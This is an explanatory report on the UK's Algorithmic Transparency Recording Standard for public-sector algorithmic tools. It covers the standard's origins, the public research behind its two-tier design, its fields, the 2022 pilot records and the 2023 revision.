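# The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard: Origins, Design and Use

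## Who created the standard, and why?

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for public bodies in the United Kingdom to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. An algorithmic tool is a product or application that relies on AI, a statistical model or some other complex algorithm. Aston and Durkee, two officials who worked on the standard, explained in 2023 that they had deliberately kept the term broad. A body fills in the template for each tool, and the completed record is published on GOV.UK, the government's website. Two government units created the standard and launched it in November 2021. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) led digital and data policy from the Cabinet Office, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the government's expert unit on the ethics of data and AI. The standard was called the Algorithmic Transparency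 Standard until January 2023.

In the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), Natalia Domagala, the office's head of data ethics, described algorithmic transparency as clear communication about how public bodies reach decisions and what part algorithmic tools play in them. Some of those decisions concern a person's liberty or entitlement to essential services, and Domagala argued that the public has a democratic right to an explanation. Yet people affected by a public body's algorithm often could not find out that it existed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) reported polling from July 2020 in which 38% of the public did not know that algorithms supported decisions using personal data. Government published a good deal about how human staff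 decide cases, and anyone could request more under freedom of information law, but it is hard to ask about a tool one has never heard of.

The usual example was the 2020 exam results. With exams cancelled in the pandemic, the UK's exam regulators used statistical models to help set pupils' grades, and the results caused a public row in August. Public opinion changed less than one might expect. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran polls in late July and mid-October, and its *Public trust and transparency* (2020) reported that awareness of algorithms in decisions about individuals had risen from 57% to 62%. Among those who were aware, the share who objected in principle even to a "fair and accurate" algorithm had risen from 19% to 23%. The exam case is also a slightly misleading example, because the public soon knew that a model was involved, whereas a tool that helps an official decide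 one person's claim attracts no such attention.

### From a promise to a template

In 2018, well before the exams, MPs asked the government for a list of the algorithms it used. Ministers replied that they were considering how best to support transparency and would set out their plans in a National Data Strategy, UKAuthority reported in *Government swerves MPs' call for algorithm list*.

In the *UK National Data Strategy*, published on 9 September 2020, ministers promised to explore "appropriate and effective mechanisms" for more transparency about algorithm-assisted decisions in the public sector. They also promised to pilot approaches with the CDEI and others "this year", but the pilots took place in 2022. Ministers committed to considering how to roll out a mechanism, but left open whether public bodies would have to use it.

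In November 2020, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, which studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI recommended that the government make transparency compulsory for every public body whose algorithms have a "significant influence on significant decisions" about individuals. *Artificial intelligence and transparency in the public sector*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, reproduces the wording that defines these terms. An algorithm has a significant influence if it affects the outcome in a meaningful way, and a decision is significant if it has a direct impact on someone, most likely an adverse legal effect or something comparably serious.

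This duty would have required public bodies to publish how they decided to use an algorithm, what type it was, where it sat in the decision process and what they had done to treat people fairly. A week later, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's blog post on public trust added the role of human oversight, the training data and its known limitations, and impact assessments covering data protection, equalities and human rights. Much of this list is still in the template.

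The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Bias Review March 12* (2021), a set of presentation slides, gives several reasons for making transparency compulsory, among them trust, democratic accountability and the effect of openness on quality. The reason most relevant to choosing a compulsory scheme over a voluntary one is that individual teams find it hard to be transparent on their own. The CDEI's earlier blog post explains that organisations keep quiet because they fear media scrutiny and an unpredictable public reaction. The public then assumes the worst, press coverage gets things wrong, and the next organisation has even more reason to keep quiet. Under a voluntary scheme, each team has to decide whether to take that risk, and the first to publish may draw all the attention, whereas no team stands out for publishing if they all have to.

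The CDEI drew on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's principle of "intelligent accountability" to warn that publishing incomplete or overly complex information could make people more worried instead of winning their trust.

The government replied on 5 July 2021 in the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021). It noted the proposed duty without accepting or rejecting it, and said that CDDO, which it had set up since the review came out, was working with the CDEI and others to develop and pilot transparency measures "later this year". Ministers firmed up the plan for a standard in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published on 22 September. Lord Agnew, the minister for efficiency and transformation, described this sequence of commitments to Parliament in a written statement on 29 November, the day of the launch (Agnew (2021), *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*). He also committed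 to revising the standard after a trial.

CDDO promoted the template as one of the world's first national standards of its kind. In the launch post, Domagala acknowledged earlier work, citing the AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, a New York City report on the algorithmic tools its agencies used, and national guidance in France and the Netherlands on what information to publish.

### The duty that did not become law

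The CDEI had recommended a mandatory obligation, but the government launched a voluntary template. The Central Digital and Data Office's press release for the launch, *UK government publishes pioneering standard for algorithmic transparency*, mentions the CDEI's recommendation and then announces that several public bodies will pilot the standard. It does not comment on the difference.

The CDEI had itself recommended that the government first define the scope of the obligation more precisely and pilot a way of implementing it. A voluntary trial fits that recommendation, provided that an obligation follows. The template also went beyond the CDEI's threshold in one respect. CDDO's first priorities included tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and many chatbots have no significant influence on a significant decision about anyone.

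A legal requirement was still possible at that point. In September 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had begun a consultation on reforming data protection law, and its proposals included compulsory transparency reporting on the use of algorithms in decision-making. Agnew told Parliament that the proposal covered public authorities, government departments and government contractors. DCMS asked what the reports should contain, whether they would build public trust and whether anyone should be exempt. The consultation closed on 19 November, ten days before CDDO launched the standard.

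The UK government published its response on 17 June 2022. Most respondents supported compulsory reporting and expected it to improve trust and accountability, particularly if reports told people how to appeal or seek redress. Many wanted no exemptions, while others thought national security and law enforcement might need full or limited ones. The government declined to legislate "at this time", saying the work was at an early stage. It pointed out that the new standard already covered the kinds of information respondents had asked for, and promised to keep piloting and to "explore policy enforcement options in the future".

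That argument addresses only half of what respondents had supported. Even if a template contains every category they wanted, the public learns nothing from it about a tool whose owner leaves it blank. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a similar point in the Law Gazette. It called compulsory reporting one of the few more positive proposals in the consultation and complained that the government had dropped it.

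"Dropped" is a fair description of the 2022 decision, because the consultation produced no legal duty. But the government acted on its promise about policy enforcement in early 2024, when it announced that it would make the standard a requirement for all central departments, as UKAuthority reported in *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard*. The requirement came more than three years after the CDEI's recommendation, and it was imposed as government policy, a weaker basis than the legislation the government had consulted on.

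### Which unit did what

Official accounts tend to credit CDDO and the CDEI jointly, but the 2021 documents show fairly clearly what each did. CDDO was the policy sponsor, the unit answerable for the policy inside government. It ran workshops with officials and outside experts to find out what they wanted public bodies to publish and in what format. Its staff then grouped the answers into categories, took them to colleagues across government, and checked whether public bodies already collected the information. CDDO also published the finished standard, which Domagala described as CDDO's work "with the support of the CDEI".

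Before the launch, the CDEI mainly contributed research with the public. According to the summary of BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the CDEI commissioned the research company to ask people what meaningful transparency would look like. The answers shaped the template's two-tier design. CDDO's launch documents describe the research as a partnership between CDDO, the CDEI and BritainThinks, which is compatible with the CDEI having commissioned it. CDDO and the CDEI also took part in a policy hackathon with the think tank Reform and a policy centre at Imperial College London, where experts from several countries worked on practical obstacles to transparency.

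CDDO and the CDEI both supported the pilot teams, and they published the first pilot records together. After that, the CDEI became more visible. In November 2021, Domagala had asked readers to send feedback to an address at the Cabinet Office, CDDO's department. By 2023, Aston and Durkee of the CDEI were directing public bodies to a CDEI address and describing how their unit helped teams complete records.

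The change of email address suggests that the CDEI had taken over day-to-day contact with users of the standard, but it is weak evidence and doesn't show who set the policy. Aston and Durkee still presented the standard as joint work. Better evidence comes from January 2025, when the CDEI's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, closed its blog. Its final post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), listed algorithmic transparency in the public sector among the unit's areas of work and announced that the staff concerned were moving to sit beside CDDO's former data ethics team. Both sides of the original partnership had evidently stayed involved in the subject until then.

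### From two units to one

Sources disagree about when CDDO was founded. Agnew told Parliament on launch day that the office dated from January 2021. CDDO's press release that day gives April 2021, as does the UK government's official page about the office, *Central Digital and Data Office*. The government probably announced the office in January and it began operating in April, which would make April the better start date.

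The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) was part of the Cabinet Office for most of its existence. In July 2024 the incoming Labour government moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), along with the Government Digital Service (GDS) (Horton, 2024, *Government relaunches DSIT as digital centre of government*). In January 2025 CDDO merged into an enlarged GDS.

The government founded the CDEI in 2018, and at the time of the launch it belonged to DCMS. It became part of DSIT when the government created that department in 2023. On 6 February 2024 it changed its name to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024). In a later answer to a parliamentary question, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), a minister said the new name did not change its remit. In January 2025 DSIT split up the unit. Its work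 on AI assurance in the wider economy went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, its public attitudes team to another part of the department, and its work on algorithmic transparency to GDS.

The enlarged GDS thus inherited the standard from both its makers. GDS explained in *Same name, new ambitions* (2025) that it had considered new names for the merged organisation but settled on the old one because people knew it. There is some continuity beyond the name, since the CDEI had mentioned in December 2020, before CDDO existed, that GDS was already exploring a transparency mechanism.

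The Government Digital Service (GDS) was still running the standard in March 2026, when its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* gave a DSIT address for enquiries. Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) that Andy Burnham's government had merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026 and returned the "digital" brief to DCMS, which raised questions about which department GDS would belong to. On 6 August Dame Chi Onwurah, a parliamentary committee chair, was still asking where DSIT's teams would go. Press reports had described the distribution, she noted in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), but ministers had yet to confirm it.

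## What does a record contain, and why does it have two tiers?

A record has a short part for the general public, Tier 1, and a much longer part, Tier 2, for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies. The two tiers come from a study that the CDEI commissioned from BritainThinks, but CDDO changed their purpose. Participants in the study were working out what a public body should tell affected people unprompted and what it could leave for curious people to look up. CDDO's template instead separates general readers from specialists, and both have to find the record themselves.

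### What the public asked for

BritainThinks ran its fieldwork online from 9 April to 7 May 2021. It recruited 36 people from across the UK, of whom 32 completed the research. The group varied in age, background, digital skills and trust in institutions, but it was not representative. Participants answered questions on a web platform and met by video in groups of six, observed by staff from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). According to the CDEI, each person spent over five hours on the research. It wanted that much time because few people knew anything about the subject. Many participants had not heard the word "algorithm", and some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example.

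Participants discussed three cases. In the parking case, a camera reads number plates and the system alerts a traffic warden to any car without a permit or an online payment. In the policing case, a tool uses past crime data to predict when and where a force will need officers. In the recruitment case, a public-sector employer uses a tool that transcribes and scores video interviews to choose whom to invite for a face-to-face interview. On a ten-point scale of trust, participants gave the parking system an average of 7.5, the policing tool 4.7 and the recruitment tool 3.9. BritainThinks attributed the differences to how likely people thought a bad outcome was and how much harm they thought it would do.

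In the first of three phases, participants gave their unprompted reactions to one of the cases. In the second, they ranked nine categories of information by importance, and in the third, they designed prototype notices. The nine categories came from discussions with the CDEI and the Cabinet Office and from a review of schemes abroad, so participants mostly ranked categories that other people had chosen, though they added a tenth, the privacy of personal data.

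Participants ranked how the algorithm works and why the body uses it highest, with almost equal scores. They ranked contact details sixth of nine, but moved them near the top once they began designing notices and imagining that something had gone wrong. Risks came third, but participants then disagreed about them because some feared that a list of risks would alarm people needlessly. One woman's trust in the policing tool fell from 7 to 5 over the study, while one man's rose from 4 to 7. Two people are limited evidence, but their scores suggest that more information can raise or lower trust.

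Participants wanted every category of information published somewhere, but expected to read very little of it. Most thought they would look only if they had a problem with a decision. Midway through the study, only 3 of 32 chose detailed access for experts, journalists and charities as the most important kind of transparency, while 12 chose simple information for the people affected. Later, after working with realistic examples, some participants admitted that they would probably never read the detail themselves, and began to think it mattered more that somebody qualified did.

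The group's solution was to divide the information into two tiers. Tier one had three items: a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and how to find out more or ask a question, including offline. Where the risk or the impact was high, a public body would actively give this information to the people affected, before or at the moment they encountered the algorithm. Tier two had ten categories, which anyone could look up on demand for every use:

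- description
- purpose
- contact
- data privacy
- data sets
- human oversight
- risks
- impact
- commercial information and third parties
- technicalities

Everything in tier one is therefore also in tier two, but the tiers differ in how the information reaches people. For tier one, participants wanted a sign at the car park entrance with a QR code or phone number, and leaflets and radio announcements about the policing tool. They wanted job applicants to see a notice in the application and later get an email explaining how the tool had assessed them. For tier two, they expected a website, plus an automated phone line for people who are not online. BritainThinks showed them Helsinki's AI register, where short summaries open into longer entries, and they wanted something similar for the UK. They liked New York City's downloadable report much less, and most assumed it was meant for academics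 or experts.

The study is less clear about when a public body would have to notify people. BritainThinks rated the policing case as low risk and medium impact in one chapter, but grouped it with recruitment among the higher-risk, higher-impact cases in others. Public bodies would have needed a clearer threshold to apply the rule.

### The fields in version 1.1

CDDO's workshops with experts and officials produced a shortlist of information that public bodies could publish. CDDO then had to find a way to give plenty of detail without making records impractical to write or hard to understand, as one of its officials explained in the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*. It addressed this problem by dividing each record into two tiers.

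The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), the schema for the first version, is a table that defines every field and shows whether a public body must complete it. Tier 1 has four fields: the tool's name, a description of how and why the body uses it, a web address for further information and a contact email. Only the web address is optional. Tier 2 has 33 fields in five groups.

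| Tier 2 group | Marked as required | Optional or unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and responsibility (7) | Organisation; external supplier; supplier's role | Team; senior responsible owner; supplier's company number; supplier's terms of access to data |
| Description (8) | Scope; benefits; type of model; phase | Alternatives considered; frequency of use; maintenance; system architecture |
| Oversight (5) | Human decisions; appeals and review | How the tool fits into the decision; what it tells the decision maker; training |
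| Information on data (6) | Dataset names; description of the data; how the data was collected; sharing agreements; access and storage | Link to the data |
| Risk mitigation and impact assessment (7) | Names of impact assessments; names of risks | Description, date and link for each assessment; description of each risk; mitigation |

CDDO marked 16 of the 33 fields as required and two as optional, and gave the other 15 no marking. It is unclear whether bodies had to fill in the unmarked fields. *Public sector AI transparency standard* (Kingsman, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), a journal commentary on the first version, reproduces the template's instructions for bodies to fill in both tiers, so CDDO may well have hoped for an answer in every field. But a team that wanted to publish as little as possible could cite the schema to justify leaving just over half of Tier 2 empty.

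The ownership fields show which company built a tool and what role the company had, so a journalist can look for the contract or for other public bodies with the same supplier. In the description group, the scope field covers uses the designers did not intend, including ones that people might wrongly suspect. The frequency field, which CDDO left unmarked, can hold the number of decisions the tool contributes to each month. Without that number, a reader cannot tell a small experiment from a system that affects thousands of people.

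Oversight is probably the most informative group of fields for anyone worried about a particular decision. "A human makes the final decision" can describe an official who studies the whole file, or one who approves whatever score appears on the screen. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how much influence the tool has and what the official sees, but v1.1 did not mark either field as required. The two required fields covered only the decisions people take and how the public can appeal.

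CDDO was strictest about data. A body had to name its datasets, list the categories of information in them, such as age or address, and separate the data that trained the model from the data it uses to make predictions. It also had to explain how and why the data was originally collected, so a reader could discover that a body had reused information gathered for another service. The requirements on risks were much looser. A body could satisfy the schema by naming a risk, such as biased results, without describing it or explaining what staff had done about it.

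Version 1.1 left out some things that people in the study had asked about. Participants wanted evidence that public-sector algorithms worked, partly because they assumed the public sector could not afford good ones, and BritainThinks had included accuracy and failure rates under technicalities. Version 1.1 had no field for performance, but the 2022 revision added one. It also had no field for the cost of a contract, and none specifically for the groups of people a tool affects, although an impact assessment might cover them.

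The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) decided to start with records for two kinds of tool. The first was any tool that deals directly with the public, such as a chatbot. The second was any tool that met all three of these conditions: it matched a set of technical specifications, could affect the public and had an impact on decision-making. The technical condition was awkward because a simple points system can decide a benefit claim just as a neural network can. CDDO called determining the scope a prominent challenge and promised to keep revisiting it. Officials later dropped the technical condition because they reasoned that a tool's use usually matters more than its complexity.

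### A fictional example: school places

The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a completed record for a fictional council that allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The council's supplier and tool are also fictional. The example comes from guidance later than v1.1, so it has some fields that v1.1 did not, but the four fields in Tier 1 are the same.

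A parent who reads only Tier 1 learns that "Y Council" uses an algorithmic tool to assign each child to a school. The tool applies the existing admissions criteria, including family preferences, distance and special needs, and the council introduced it to save work and reduce errors. Tier 1 also includes a link to the council's admissions page and an email address for the admissions team. The guidance recommends no more than a couple of sentences for each Tier 1 answer, but the description in its example has seven.

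Tier 2 gives a rather different impression by explaining that the tool only recommends an allocation. The admissions team and the schools check the recommendation, officers can override it, and a director approves the result before families hear anything. The old process relied on complicated spreadsheets and one staff member's knowledge, and the new one should save five full-time employees four weeks' work. Parents have two weeks to appeal, and will probably succeed only if they can show that the criteria were misapplied.

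The technical fields describe two models, one of which distributes places according to rules. The other is a supplier's proprietary neural network, trained on transport and telecommunications data, which estimates each child's journey to school and passes the estimate to the first model. Tier 1 lists travel time only as a criterion that schools might adopt in future, but in Tier 2 it is already an input. This may be a slip in an invented example, but a parent reading only the summary of a real record could miss a discrepancy that a specialist could spot.

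Specialists would find other details to follow up. The fictional council checks whether children get a preferred school at similar rates whatever their sex or religion, and reconfigures the model if its measure of parity falls below 0.85. It also counts how often staff override the tool and how often appeals succeed, and a journalist could ask for those figures. The record lists the risk that estimated travel times will not match real journeys, which the council addresses by letting families see the estimates before they apply.

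A parent whose child has just missed a place would want some of this too, especially the deadline for appeals. Version 1.1 already placed appeals in Tier 2. BritainThinks had included the appeal process in the contact category it showed participants, and those designing the notices moved that category into tier one. CDDO kept the email address in Tier 1 but put appeals with the specialist material in Tier 2.

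### Publication without notification

CDDO largely kept the study's division of content. The four fields in Tier 1 cover the description, purpose and contact details that participants wanted up front, and most of the ten categories appear in Tier 2. The central collection of records on GOV.UK also resembles the Helsinki register that participants had admired.

Version 1.1 omits the active half of the proposal. It does not require a public body to tell people that an algorithm is involved in their case, and it has no field for recording whether the body does so. Under the later guidance, bodies send the finished record to the team that runs the standard, which checks that it is complete and readable and uploads it to GOV.UK. The UK government encourages bodies to link to the record from their own websites but does not ask them to notify anyone. Other rules, such as data protection law, may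 still require a body to tell people.

The change seems to have happened between June and November 2021. When the CDEI summarised the study in June, it still described tier one as up-front communication to those affected. By the launch, the Central Digital and Data Office was summarising the same recommendation as basic information for non-experts and more detail for experts, with no mention of notices. The CDDO official writing for the Open Government Partnership gave a similar summary and added, "We implemented this recommendation". None of these accounts explains the change. One plausible reason is that notices take more work, because a team has to rewrite letters, forms or signs, whereas it can fill in a template without changing its service. Still, adding a field for how the body informs the people affected would have taken very little work.

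The omission hardly matters for a low-stakes use such as the car park, since BritainThinks concluded that publishing the full information on demand would probably be enough. It does matter for the recruitment tool, because an applicant who does not know that software scored the interview has no reason to search GOV.UK for a record of it, however clear its Tier 1 is.

BritainThinks expected publication alone to do little for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look. It thought signs, letters and local announcements would do more. The forecast is reasonable, but the study did not test it. Participants were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations, and nobody compared people who had received a notice with people who had not. Higher trust is also a doubtful measure of transparency, since an accurate record of a bad tool ought to lower trust. The better case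 for passive publication is that experts will read the records and report problems, as some participants hoped. That depends on Tier 2 being complete, so the 15 unmarked fields are a more serious weakness than they first appear.

Kingsman and colleagues were more favourable. They thought two tiers were a reasonable way to serve different readers, and knew of no other algorithm register that divided its information by audience. They supported testing the standard in practice before writing any law. They expected publication to pressure algorithm owners to follow good practice, and perhaps to compete over it. Seven of the eight authors were affiliated with Holistic AI, a London company that audits algorithms, so they had a commercial interest in wider disclosure. The paper suggested, for instance, that a third-party audit could supply most of the information on data and risks.

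They worried that public bodies would treat human oversight as the standard answer to every risk, even though human overseers can reintroduce bias. They also pointed out that the template does not address the digital divide or how citizens will come to understand an algorithm and its effect on them. Participants in the BritainThinks study had also raised the digital divide, and suggested phone lines and leaflets. The template's instructions, as reproduced in the commentary, mentioned offline ways to ask a question, but the schema provided only for a web address and an email.

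The makers of the standard did not reply to the commentary directly. The closest thing to an answer is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (October 2022), a post about feedback in general that does not mention the commentary. It describes comments from the pilot teams, an open call to the public and two roundtables attended by around 100 supplier representatives. The resulting changes mostly concerned what a body writes in its record. The CDEI also said that it was starting to investigate options for publishing completed records and giving access to them, and would first study what users needed.

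## What did the pilots find, and what did the 2023 version change?

The pilots ran from January to summer 2022. Teams that took part found the template useful but were unsure who should fill it in, when, and how much to write. In response, CDDO and the CDEI published a revised version, v2.1, in January 2023, with many more compulsory fields and separate guidance.

### How the pilots worked

CDDO and CDEI's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) sets out five steps. The two units met each team for an introductory session, then held a workshop on how the template applied to the tool the team had chosen. The team wrote a first draft with their help. The units held a second workshop to ask how the team had found the exercise, then published the record on GOV.UK. It would be hard to give this much help with each record for hundreds of tools.

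More than ten teams took part, the UK government reported in an entry for the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thanked nine by name:

- Bristol City Council
- the Food Standards Agency
- the Data Products team at GDS, previously called GOV.UK Data Labs
- Hampshire and Thames Valley Police
- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection
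- the National Archives
- a joint team from NHS Digital and the Department of Health and Social Care
- Police Scotland
- West Midlands Police

Six of the nine pilot organisations had published a record by the time of the relaunch. Bristol, the National Archives and Police Scotland had not, and the published accounts of the pilots do not explain why. Bristol was the only council among the nine, so the pilots produced no example from a council for others to copy.

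### What the records disclosed

The first two records came out on 1 June 2022. One of them, *GOV.UK Data Labs (Cabinet Office): Related Links* (2022), covers the tool that picks the "related content" links shown on most GOV.UK pages. The team explained that every three weeks it trains an algorithm called node2vec on the routes that consenting visitors took through the site. The tool then links each page to the five most similar pages. A list of excluded pages keeps out insensitive suggestions, such as air accident reports. The team linked to its source code, so a programmer could check much of this. But it entered "n/a" for the senior responsible owner, and identified its data protection assessment only by the reference number of an internal document.

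Some of the team's figures are inconsistent. It wrote that about 2,000 of 600,000 items had related links before the tool arrived, which would leave more than 99% without them, but it also wrote that 98% of pages had none. It reported that about 5% of visits led to a click on a related link. A month later, GDS's *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision-making* (2022) gave 2% to 3%. The record used traffic data from January and the blog post used data from May, so fewer people may have been clicking, or the team may have counted differently.

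The other record that day, from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital (2022), covered a tool with far more serious consequences. QCovid estimates a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and then going to hospital or dying, using factors such as age, ethnicity, deprivation and existing illnesses. In February 2021 officials used an early version to add patients to the list of people advised to shield, which also gave them priority for vaccination. By 2022 clinicians were using QCovid to discuss risk with patients, and 2,180 assessments were completed in the first three months of that year.

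The department and NHS Digital named four suppliers, linked to a redacted contract and reproduced a sample result. The patient in the sample had a 0.0102% risk of dying after a positive test, 1.1 times that of someone of the same age and sex without the patient's other risk factors. The two bodies warned that the absolute risks came from a study that predated newer variants, so the tool was mainly a guide to relative risk. They gave no accuracy figures, and v1.1 had no field for them. They also did not state how many people the early version had put on the shielding list. The only impact assessment they named was a clinical one. To explain how they had reduced the risks, they referred readers to a hazard log, but published only extracts from it.

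Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a much longer record on 14 October 2022, about the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT). After an incident, DARAT is meant to predict whether more domestic offending will follow within a year and to grade the case as standard, medium or high risk. A supervising officer would see the grade before deciding the risk level. Officers already used a 27-question checklist called DASH. The forces reported that DASH was right in 46.83% of cases when the developers scored it against DARAT's definitions of risk. The developers' first model did 20 percentage points better, so it was right about two times in three. The comparison somewhat favours DARAT because, as the forces pointed out, DASH was not designed to make predictions.

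The forces listed more than 40 risks, each with a description and a mitigation. One was that officers might follow the model when they should use their own discretion. DARAT was still in development, so the record had gaps. Staff had not yet designed an appeals process or the training for officers, and they planned to assess the tool's effect on equality later.

West Midlands Police (2022) published a record on the same day about a one-off statistical analysis of rape and serious sexual offence investigations. Its analysts had delivered their findings more than two and a half years earlier, in February 2020. The force disclosed every variable it had used, including the apparent ethnicity of victims and suspects. It entered "N/A" for the contact email, although v1.1 marked that field as required, and CDDO and the CDEI still published the record.

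The pilots produced two police records, one about a tool that officers were not yet using and one about a project that had already finished. The remaining two records, published on 6 July, covered an automatic email reply at the ICO and a Food Standards Agency tool, then on trial, that helps councils decide which food businesses to inspect first. In its OECD entry, the UK government listed having too few "high impact" cases as a potential failure of the pilot phase, because such cases would best show whether the standard builds public trust. It planned to approach a broader range of teams in response.

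### Could an outsider use them?

In *Algorithmic transparency*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells read the first four records to see whether they would help anyone hold a public body to account. For each tool, Sanchez-Graells imagined what could go badly wrong, then checked whether the team had dealt with that risk or had at least published enough for a critic to challenge it.

The results were mixed. On Related Links, Sanchez-Graells noticed that editors corrected the automatic links only two or three times a month across some 600,000 items. That could mean the links were good, or that nobody had time to check them. In a comment under the GDS blog post, a reader whose team managed GOV.UK pages reported finding unrelated links on them and having no access to change them, which is slight evidence of neglect. GDS replied that departments' managing editors could request a change.

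The ICO's tool sorts about 23,000 emails a month and replies with a link to an online form when it is at least 80% certain that the writer wants to change a business address. The ICO had considered people who should have received the link and did not, but Sanchez-Graells pointed out that it had overlooked people who asked about something else and got the link by mistake. It was also unclear whether staff still read an email after the tool had answered it.

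The Food Standards Agency did better. Its staff had identified possible bias against certain types of business and the danger that inspectors would rely too much or too little on the predictions. These were close to the risks Sanchez-Graells had thought of independently. But the agency had pasted in the same paragraph twice with different dates, and Sanchez-Graells concluded that records needed dates and version numbers. He also thought QCovid should have had a separate record for each of its two very different uses.

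Sanchez-Graells still thought that any transparency from the standard improved on the existing situation, and could make most of these criticisms only because the teams had published so much detail. The post ends by predicting that the quality of the records would fall as their number grew and the support given during the pilots disappeared.

### What teams and suppliers reported

According to CDDO and CDEI, the pilot teams supported algorithmic transparency in general but were mindful of its risks. Completing the template helped them ask useful questions internally. Writing the record had also made the GDS team clarify its assumptions and justify using the tool, and it left an explanation for future colleagues. The QCovid team thought the documentation could help explain to patients how clinicians arrive at a recommendation.

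The teams' difficulties were mostly practical. They wanted to know how much detail each field needed, who in an organisation should be responsible for the template, and when in a tool's life to complete it. Leaving these questions open can lead to incomplete records. A data scientist can describe the model but may not know how caseworkers use it, and a record written during development, like DARAT's, has to leave out whatever the team has not yet decided.

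Many tools come from private companies, so CDDO and the CDEI also consulted suppliers through two roundtables, one hosted by the trade association techUK and the other by the Crown Commercial Service, a government purchasing agency. The UK government later reported that 97% of suppliers supported the policy, but did not say how many had answered or what they were asked. It is also easy to support a voluntary scheme in principle, so it would have been more useful to ask suppliers how much information about their products they would let customers publish.

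All this feedback may be biased. The teams had agreed to take part, so they were probably keener on transparency than most, and the units that collected their views were also promoting the standard.

### What the police thought

The fullest outside evidence comes from a study of policing that ran alongside the pilots. Its lead researcher, Marion Oswald, sat on the CDEI's advisory board, so it was not wholly independent either. *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (Oswald, Chambers and colleagues, 2022) reported the findings first, and *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. The researchers interviewed 16 people online in February and March 2022. Ten worked for police organisations, and six were consultants or worked for companies involved in police technology.

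The interviewees agreed that the standard's scope was unclear. Some could not tell whether it covered software for personnel or maintenance, or tools that forces already had. They disagreed about whether to publish as much as possible or only what was relevant to the general public. One police interviewee worried about publishing accuracy rates without context, since "60% doesn't sound very good at all". DARAT's early figures, for example, had the model right two times in three, which sounds poor until readers learn how often the existing method is right.

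Most interviewees nevertheless saw some benefit. Forces could learn from each other's records, and openness could strengthen public consent to policing. Interviewees also worried about the workload and about partial accounts prompting more freedom of information requests. Some feared that criminals would exploit the published information. A tool that predicts whether police can solve a crime may use only a few inputs, and one commercial interviewee suggested that an offender who knew those inputs could avoid leaving that evidence. The same person thought this unlikely in domestic abuse cases because emotions run too high.

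Oswald and colleagues found no overriding reason to keep the police out of the standard, given suitable exemptions. They recommended starting with a defined list of high-risk tools, such as those that give individuals a risk score, and writing suppliers' disclosure duties into contracts. They also suggested a shorter "Standard-Lite" for early-stage projects, so that a force could get public reactions before spending much on a tool. For sensitive tools, they suggested a non-public version that independent oversight bodies could inspect.

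Zilka and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were volunteers who may not have reflected the views of chief officers, and that some had never completed the template. The researchers also had too little time to establish whether further interviews would have raised new themes. They stressed that they had spoken to the likely authors of records, and that readers might want something quite different. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that the two pilot records were still the only ones police forces had submitted.

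### From v1.1 to v2.1

The schema for the new version is *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1*. The date it displays, 2 December 2021, is that of the web page, which also holds v1.1. Tier 1 kept its four fields, with added advice to give a team's email address instead of an individual's. Tier 2 grew from 33 fields to 35 and was considerably rearranged.

| Part of the template | v1.1 | v2.1 | What changed |
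|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and title | 0 | 9 | New: record number, version, three dates, title, organisation, phase, one-sentence description |
| Tier 1 | 4 | 4 | Same fields |
| Owner and responsibility | 7 | 9 | New: whether a supplier was involved; procurement procedure |
| Description and rationale | 8 | 5 | New: optional detailed description; previous process. Five technical fields moved out |
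| Decision-making process (formerly oversight) | 5 | 5 | Same topics, stricter requirements except on appeals |
| Technical specification and data | 6 | 14 | New: model performance; data cleaning; data completeness and representativeness. Five technical fields moved in |
| Risks and impact assessments | 7 | 2 | Seven fields merged into two |
| Annex | 0 | 1 | New and optional |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) linked several of these changes to feedback. The detailed description gave teams the single place they had wanted for explaining fully how a tool works. Teams tended to consider technical details and data together, so the CDEI merged the two groups. It added the metadata to show when a body had published or amended a record, which also addressed Sanchez-Graells's complaint about undated versions. Zilka and colleagues listed the new fields on performance and data among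 the changes made partly in response to their study.

Required fields in Tier 2 rose from 16 to 23, while fields with no marking fell from 15 to one, the link to the system architecture. Bodies now had to explain how much a tool influences a decision and what it shows the decision maker. In the notes for these fields, they were also asked for any internal procedures that document how far the tool has influenced decisions.

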